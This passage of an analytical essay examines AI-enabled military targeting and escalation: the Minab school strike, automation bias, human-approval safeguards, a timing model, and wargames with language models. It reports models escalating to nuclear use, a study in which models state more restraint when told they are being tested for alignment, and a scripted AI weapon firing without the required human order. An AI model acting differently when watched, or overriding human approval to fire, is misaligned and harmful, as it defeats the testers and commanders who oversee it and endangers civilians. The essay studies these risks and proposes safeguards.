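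Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that such systems still amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. That is plausible for the first two days of the campaign, when American forces struck more than 600 targets a day. Völkerrechtsblog notes that accounts of the strike attribute the lack of fresh verification to the fast pace of the war's early phase. But the pace can explain only the last missed chance to catch the error, since the record had been wrong for years before the campaign, without that time pressure. AI may therefore have contributed indirectly through the speed of the campaign, but a direct role in selecting the school is unproven.

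The evidence suggests that Central Command, a theatre-level headquarters, approved the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, quotes a person who said the building was on record as a factory and was an approved target. Another source recalled initial confusion about why it was on the list. Senator Tim Kaine's July letter to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026) refers to "lists of verified targets". Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and can request a check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. It is unclear whether anyone did so. Public accounts don't identify the officer who approved the school as a target, or establish whether that officer considered it separately from the rest of the list.

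An official answer has been slow to come. The inquiry is led by a general from outside the chain of command involved, according to Lawfare. Its findings reached Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that further delay was necessary because the missteps went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release its report until after the November elections.

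Minab suggests that a slower process or a more senior officer may not make approval meaningful. People with authority at one of the highest headquarters in the armed forces reviewed the target over several years. But they all relied on the same record, so the later reviews added confidence without adding information. A machine-run chain of command could repeat this pattern in seconds.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives that cannot write legislation, heard similar concerns at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control once AI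 shortens the time to intervene. The witnesses stated the problem clearly, but the list included no serving commander or software company representative to explain how approval works in practice.

### What each level can see

When an approval moves up the chain of command, the person giving it knows less about the ground and more about the politics. At the river, the difference is roughly like this when people hold every post.

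| Level | What it knows best | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drone team | What the camera shows now | Why this vehicle matters |
| Captain | The crossing and who is near it | What a few hours' delay is worth to the division |
| Battalion commander | How the companies depend on one another | Who is on a particular truck |
| Colonel | The purpose of the defence and the danger at the border | Whether the ford is empty |
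| Division commander | The wider battle and the neutral government's likely response | Almost everything at the river |

Approval is most useful when it comes from a commander who knows the reasons for refusing. A colonel can judge whether to defend a ford when the strongest argument against it is a neutral border, because the border is on the map. But the colonel is a poor judge of a strike on a truck carrying a family, because he or she may not know the family is there. Sending every doubtful strike to a higher level can therefore lead to worse decisions.

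Automation makes this trade worse. A human captain who reports that the ford is clear has usually seen it or spoken to someone who has, and the colonel can ask what the captain saw. If software runs the company and the battalion, the colonel learns about the ford from the same machines whose plan needs approval. Suppose the company's program forwards one report in ten, and the battalion's program forwards one in ten of those. The colonel then sees one report in a hundred, selected by the software.

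This is a problem for the view that machines may fill every level below the commander who sets the mission. Each person an army removes from the lower levels was also an independent source of information for the people above. The colonel keeps the same authority but has fewer and fewer grounds for refusing. Keeping human commanders with small staffs reduces the problem, because a captain and a battalion commander can still contradict the planner. It does not help when the error concerns something none of them can see, such as a building hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

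An army could give the colonel a source of information that no planning software has filtered, such as a scout or a drone feed. The source would have to provide little enough information for the colonel to take in before deciding. Checking one live picture of the ford before approving the move south would help the colonel judge the move more than a hundred pages on how the planning software reached its recommendation.

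### Limits, delays and second opinions

A quota could limit how many targets one officer may approve in a shift. At 20 minutes per target, the limit for a 12-hour shift would be 36. Commanders would then have to add reviewers or strike fewer targets, which would at least make clear what they must give up to keep human judgment. A quota suits a theatre headquarters better than a company, where the captain has nobody to share the work with.

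Forced delay is simpler, since software can refuse to accept an approval until a set time has passed. This prevents an officer from approving forty strikes in a minute. But it can't make the officer think, and one who trusts the machine may just wait out the delay. It also wouldn't suit the dynamic targets that made up almost a third of the Iran total, because many would be gone before the delay ended. Delay makes most sense for fixed targets and for changes of plan such as the move to the ford.

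Independent checks address the failure at Minab more directly, provided they draw on different evidence. Skitka and her colleagues found in a later experiment that two people were as likely as one to miss what the automated aid missed and to follow its wrong advice. A second officer who reads the same screen is therefore a weak safeguard. A better rule, which software could easily enforce, would make a target's approval expire when its imagery reaches a certain age and require a new image to renew it. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also want software to compare human-made target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The officer would then have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

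Checks of this kind also need staff, which the United States has been cutting. Human Rights Watch (2026) credits American forces with earlier improvements, including the use of several intelligence sources for each target and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the authorisation level for lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team for this work shrank from ten people to one. At 342 targets a day, a team of ten could have spent about 20 minutes on each target, but one person could not have looked at them all.

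An army can also make refusing a target as easy as approving it. If the software requires a written reason for a refusal but only one click for an approval, approving takes less effort. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference. Skitka and her colleagues found that people deferred less to automation when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, so it would help if officers knew that someone would read their reasons. Commanders would have to judge officers by how often they were right, because judging them by the number of targets they approved would reward approving targets without examining them.

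Headquarters could test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting false targets in the queue. Airport security services test screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. A planted target might be a school with an outdated label. If reviewers approved most of these, their other approvals would deserve little confidence, whatever their rank. A separate program would have to stop any planted target from reaching a weapon, and even then many commanders would allow such tests only in exercises. Without some measurement like this, an officer who approves everything looks excellent. If one target in a hundred is wrong, that officer is right 99 percent of the time but would approve 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets.

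In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes suspending an AI system from comparable missions when there is credible evidence that it was involved in grave civilian harm. The suspension would last until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when failures pass an agreed limit. Commanders will object that Maven supported almost every strike in Iran, so even a partial suspension could halt much of a campaign. They could prepare for that by keeping enough trained people to plan without the system, which would also preserve the expertise reviewers need to question it.

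## Whether automating several levels speeds up escalation

A colonel who takes 20 minutes over each target may face an enemy whose machines respond in seconds. That gives both armies a reason to take people out of their chains of command. Some researchers fear this could lead to a "flash war", in which a small clash grows into a large war before any commander understands what is happening. Escalation is a rise in the scale, intensity or political stakes of a conflict. The danger depends on how each side's machines respond to the other's and how far they can go without human approval. Speed alone doesn't cause escalation, since two machines could fire at each other rapidly without either increasing its attacks.

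### How a small clash could grow

Fast replies leave little time to find out what happened. If an explosion destroys one of the brigade's drone trucks at the river, the cause could be an enemy shell, a battery fire or a stray missile from the neutral country. A human crew that needs ten minutes to prepare a reply may learn which it was, but software that replies in eight seconds has to act on what its sensors picked up in that time. Commanders can face the same pressure even when they make the decision themselves. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that links Poland to Lithuania, and offers several defensive options. With only minutes to respond, officers could not check the warning and might just trust it.

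A human chain of command also has delays that can act as unplanned safeguards. When a captain asks the battalion for permission to fire near a boundary, and the battalion asks the brigade, each request takes time. Meanwhile, new reports arrive, tempers cool and someone may object. In 1962 almost all of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Kennedy had nearly a week before he announced his decision to impose a naval blockade instead. Three machines in a row could pass a captain's request up and return an order in less than a minute.

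The newest risk comes from two automated forces responding to each other. Suppose each side programs its software to answer an attack with equal force, a rule meant to keep the fighting small. If both programs overestimate the force of every attack by 10 percent, each exchange (one reply from each side) is 21 percent more violent than the last. After ten exchanges the fighting is nearly seven times as violent, even though both programs have followed their rule. An army that tested only its own software might never notice the problem.

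Machines can also send signals that no person meant to send. If the brigade's planner moves the reserves to the ford, it may switch on air-defence radars to protect them. The neutral government could take radars a kilometre from its border as preparation for an attack. A human staff officer might have telephoned that government first. Stephen Herzog, a scholar of nuclear nonproliferation, describes a more serious case in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. American forces try to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. Battle-management software then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is an efficient way to hit the target, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it is under nuclear attack.

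Automation could cause escalation even by working well. The same article quotes James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away if the United States were quickly winning a war over Taiwan because it used AI much better than China did.

### The flash crash of 2010

Researchers usually illustrate a flash war with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the investigators' findings. Between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index. Fast automated traders traded 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds. At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's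 software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices steadied, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

The five-second halt came just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Nobody could think the matter through in that time, so the halt probably worked by breaking the chain of automatic responses rather than by bringing in human judgment. Regulators soon added longer halts for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that new rules in June required exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five.

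The crash shows how programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is a poor guide to how a war would stop. An exchange can halt every trader at once, but nobody has the power to halt both armies in a war. Foreign Policy had already published an article in 2018 warning that battlefields lack such circuit breakers. Share prices also recovered because investors had a reason to buy shares that had become cheap, and nothing in a battle so reliably returns violence to its earlier level. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but an army can't undo the deaths a strike has caused.

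Automation is in one respect safer in war than in trading, because physical constraints limit how fast and how far it can escalate. A sell order takes effect in a fraction of a second, while a drone has to fly to its target, and an army can run out of drones.

### A toy model of timing

A simple model can show how much the number of people in the chain affects the pace of escalation. It uses planning times from the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, about 16 minutes for people and 8 seconds for software. Each army has three levels, a company, a battalion and a brigade, and each level must make one decision before the army can reply to an attack. The model leaves out the time weapons take to reach their targets and assumes that every human decision takes the same time.

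| Who decides on each side | Time for one side to reply | Exchanges per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 48 minutes | 0.6 |
| Two people and one machine | 32 minutes 8 seconds | 0.9 |
| One person and two machines | 16 minutes 16 seconds | 1.8 |
| Three machines | 24 seconds | 75 |
| The lowest machine, without asking upward | 8 seconds | 225 |

Replacing two of the three people on each side only triples the pace, while replacing the last one multiplies it by about 40. Which level keeps the person doesn't affect the pace here, because every reply has to pass through all three levels.

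The bottom row shows how an army could keep that person and still lose the benefit. Suppose the colonel is human, but the company's machines may return fire without approval from above, and the enemy's machines may do the same. Sixty exchanges then take place while the colonel makes a single 16-minute decision, though an official could truthfully say that the brigade was under human command the whole time.

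The pace of escalation therefore depends on which loops can close without a person. A loop closes when one side's machines act, the other side's machines respond, and the first side's machines respond in turn. A human sergeant who must approve every response slows the fight more than a human general whose approval isn't required.

The model also shows why a small bias in the software can matter so much. The ten exchanges that made the fighting almost seven times as intense would take 16 hours with three people on each side, eight minutes with three machines, and less than three minutes if the lowest machines replied on their own. If both programs instead underestimated every attack by 10 percent, the fighting would shrink to about an eighth of its original intensity in the same eight minutes.

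An army that keeps one person in its chain of command is only partly protected from rapid escalation if its enemy keeps none. The two sides have between three and four exchanges an hour if the enemy's machines wait for each reply, but machines that don't wait can act about 40 times before the army replies once.

The time weapons take to reach their targets would slow these exchanges. If a drone takes five minutes to arrive, three machines on each side would complete fewer than six exchanges an hour, still about ten times as many as three people would. Even the machines at the lowest level would complete fewer than two exchanges while the colonel decides. The figure of 60 applies mainly to actions that take effect almost immediately, such as jamming and cyberattacks.

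### A war game with thinking machines

The best-known war game on the subject comes from the American think tank RAND, which published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies had all fielded many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article from December 2020 describes the main moves:

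1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI adviser called Laoshi, with little effect.
2. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
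5. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

In this account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. Blockades and submarine hunts usually take days, so events probably did not overwhelm the players within seconds. The lone destroyer's move baffled the American side because a machine had chosen it. China also seems to have treated the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody was on board, but destroying them led to an attack on a crewed submarine.

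According to the Sasakawa article, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, since losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. It was most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. An army that automated its battalion and brigade but kept infantry on the riverbank would have the second arrangement. The United States and Japan mostly used the first in RAND's game, but its drawback was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

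This was one game about technology that did not yet exist, so different players might have stopped at the blockade. It is better evidence that machine decisions can confuse an opponent than it is of how often those decisions would start a larger war.

### Language models in a crisis

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21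 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

An early game also suggests that a cautious machine can make a crisis worse. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game from December 2023 in which GPT-4 and a team of people separately managed the same simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation, and the players representing China then attacked two groups of Taiwanese islands. Against the more aggressive human team, China backed down. The game proves little, because it ran only once and the Chinese side was played by Americans who were not fully separated from the human team, but it is a reason not to assume that a restrained planner is safe.

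Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling more than 300 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each stage.

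| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Opponents responded to nuclear actions by reducing their own level of force only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, however badly it was losing.

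GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines limited the number of turns in a game, not the time for each decision, so this difference is not evidence about speed. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

In a much larger benchmark, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of playing out a crisis. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Most of these answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers. When the researchers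 asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Two commanders who consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore receive different advice.

A model's answers can also change when it has reason to think it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost. The average rating was about 21. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to about 7, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 afterward.

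Chupilkin does not conclude that any model deceived its testers. But the result makes safety tests of military planning models less useful, because a model that shows restraint in a scenario labelled as a test may be more willing to attack when used in a headquarters. Testers should at least run the same scenarios with and without the label.

### From presidents to battalions

Most of these models played national leaders or their advisers. A model planning for a battalion would have no nuclear weapons to threaten with and would work within orders from above, so none of the percentages apply to it directly. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that the games from King's College London, where Payne works, offer limited insight even into how real nuclear crises escalate.

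The design of a game may affect escalation as much as the model does. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. In two versions, the players set their own goals and found ways to avoid war. In a third, the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. Each version had only a few runs, and the players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu as in Payne's games, so League and Dawson do not claim to know what made the difference. An earlier essay in War on the Rocks found it plausible that the way developers train models on human feedback causes them to escalate.

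If goals are the cause, the problem could be worse at the lower levels of command. A president can redefine success during a crisis, but a machine-run battalion always has a goal that someone else has set, such as keeping the column on the far bank, and it may have no authority to accept less.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closer to the work of a targeting staff. Three older models chose targets in 90 simulated crises. The average civilian harm they accepted, on a scale designed for the study, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Such a rise would make rapid exchanges dangerous, because machines could run through many turns before a person noticed the change. But the models still acted for whole nations. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020)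 studied fights between military companies, but it compared remotely operated vehicles with fully autonomous ones.

None of the games examined here varied which echelon was human, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a human captain slows escalation more than a human colonel does.

Such a game would be feasible. With either a person or a machine at each of three levels, there are eight arrangements, and 30 runs of each would make 240 games. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of a single model would be enough to answer their question about goals. Models could play every role in most of the games, with a 16-minute delay standing in for each person. Real officers could then play a smaller number, to show whether people use the delay to think or only to catch up. Researchers could count the exchanges before the first human decision and measure how close the strikes came to the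 neutral border.

### Better information as a brake

Some researchers think AI could make a crisis calmer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that writers on accidental war often overlook how more information can reduce tension. If software quickly established that a battery fire had destroyed the truck at the river, it could prevent a reply that a frightened crew might otherwise order. A drone can also wait to see whether an approaching vehicle is hostile, since nobody dies if it waits too long.

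CSIS tested part of this idea in early 2023. It asked 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to manage a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. Both received the same information, except that only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI. In the opening round, before any shooting, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

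The result counts against the claim that the mere presence of AI makes leaders reckless, but it is weak evidence about a machine-run chain of command. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a real difference. The rival followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, and people made every decision at human speed. CSIS thinks a person will almost certainly stay involved in such crises, but that assumption is safer for a president than for a company-level drone unit. The players worried that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for deliberate escalation.

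Automatic retaliation might also deter an attack. Michael Horowitz has imagined Kennedy programming the ships blockading Cuba in 1962 to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to pass. Soviet leaders would have known the ships would fire, even if they doubted Kennedy's resolve. But the threat would have been safe only if the system made no mistakes and every Soviet captain understood the threat. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be destabilising for similar reasons.

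Information that arrives quickly can also be false. During the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, misinformation flooded social media on both sides. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, this misinformation obscured what was happening on the battlefield and pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions.

The argument that AI can calm a conflict is therefore much stronger for software that informs people than for software that responds to attacks. An army can use the first kind without the second. For example, the brigade could use machines to establish within seconds what destroyed the truck and still let the captain decide how to respond.

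### Pauses, hotlines and limits on retaliation

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants to adapt the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading, to war. A treaty would define a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, software on every side would suspend or reduce attacks, while reconnaissance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center admits that an aggressor might benefit by staying just below the limit. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre called circuit breakers vital and said he thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic.

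Such a treaty would be hard to verify. Each side would have to believe that the other's software contained the circuit breaker and that nobody would remove it once the war began. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles. Inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked identical from outside, but software gives off nothing comparable for an inspector to measure.

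An army can build a pause into its own machines without a treaty. If the lowest machines in the timing model must stop after every ten exchanges until a person has studied the situation for 16 minutes, the pace falls from 225 exchanges an hour to about 32. But a pause that stopped everything would leave the brigade unable to shoot down incoming drones, and an enemy who discovered the rule could provoke ten exchanges and then attack during the pause.

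A limit on local retaliation avoids most of this problem. The company's machines could intercept any incoming drone on their own but would need a person's approval to strike the place it came from. This usually breaks the loop, because an interception over the brigade's own position gives the enemy's machines much less to respond to than a strike on their launchers. The limit also requires no agreement with the enemy. However, the launchers may fire again or move away while the captain decides. Interception carries risks too, as the Patriot crews found in 2003, so permission to intercept should also be limited by place and time.

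Where waiting would be too dangerous, the colonel could allow a fixed number of return strikes before someone has to decide whether to continue. The colonel could also keep the strikes well away from the border and forbid any weapon larger than the one the enemy used. The strike limit has to apply to the whole brigade, not to each drone team.

A hotline helps only if people have time to use it. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, so their leaders could communicate quickly. A line between presidents would do little about two drone companies whose jammers had reacted to each other 60 times in 16 minutes. At the river, a line from the colonel's headquarters to the neutral country's border command would be more useful, because an officer could explain the radars before switching them on. The planner would have to send its order to that officer first,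 which is another reason to keep a person between the plan and its execution.

Governments could also agree in advance on what to do after a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. If the new agreement included a quick way to report accidents, it would address a problem in Payne's games, where only one side knew an attack had been unintended. The other side would still need a reason to believe the report, since an attacker could falsely blame its software. Tamper-resistant logs might help if the two sides could agree on who examines them.

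All of these limits work only if the machines obey them. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution game in which players acting as China's military leaders considered an AI system for defending their ships. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group kept it in a mode that required a final human order before it fired, however dangerous the crisis became. In the game's script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway. Because the failure was scripted, it isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it is a good reason to put a limit on retaliation in a separate, simple program that controls the arming switch. Testers could then feed the planner false reports of an attack and check that no weapon arms itself without a person's approval.
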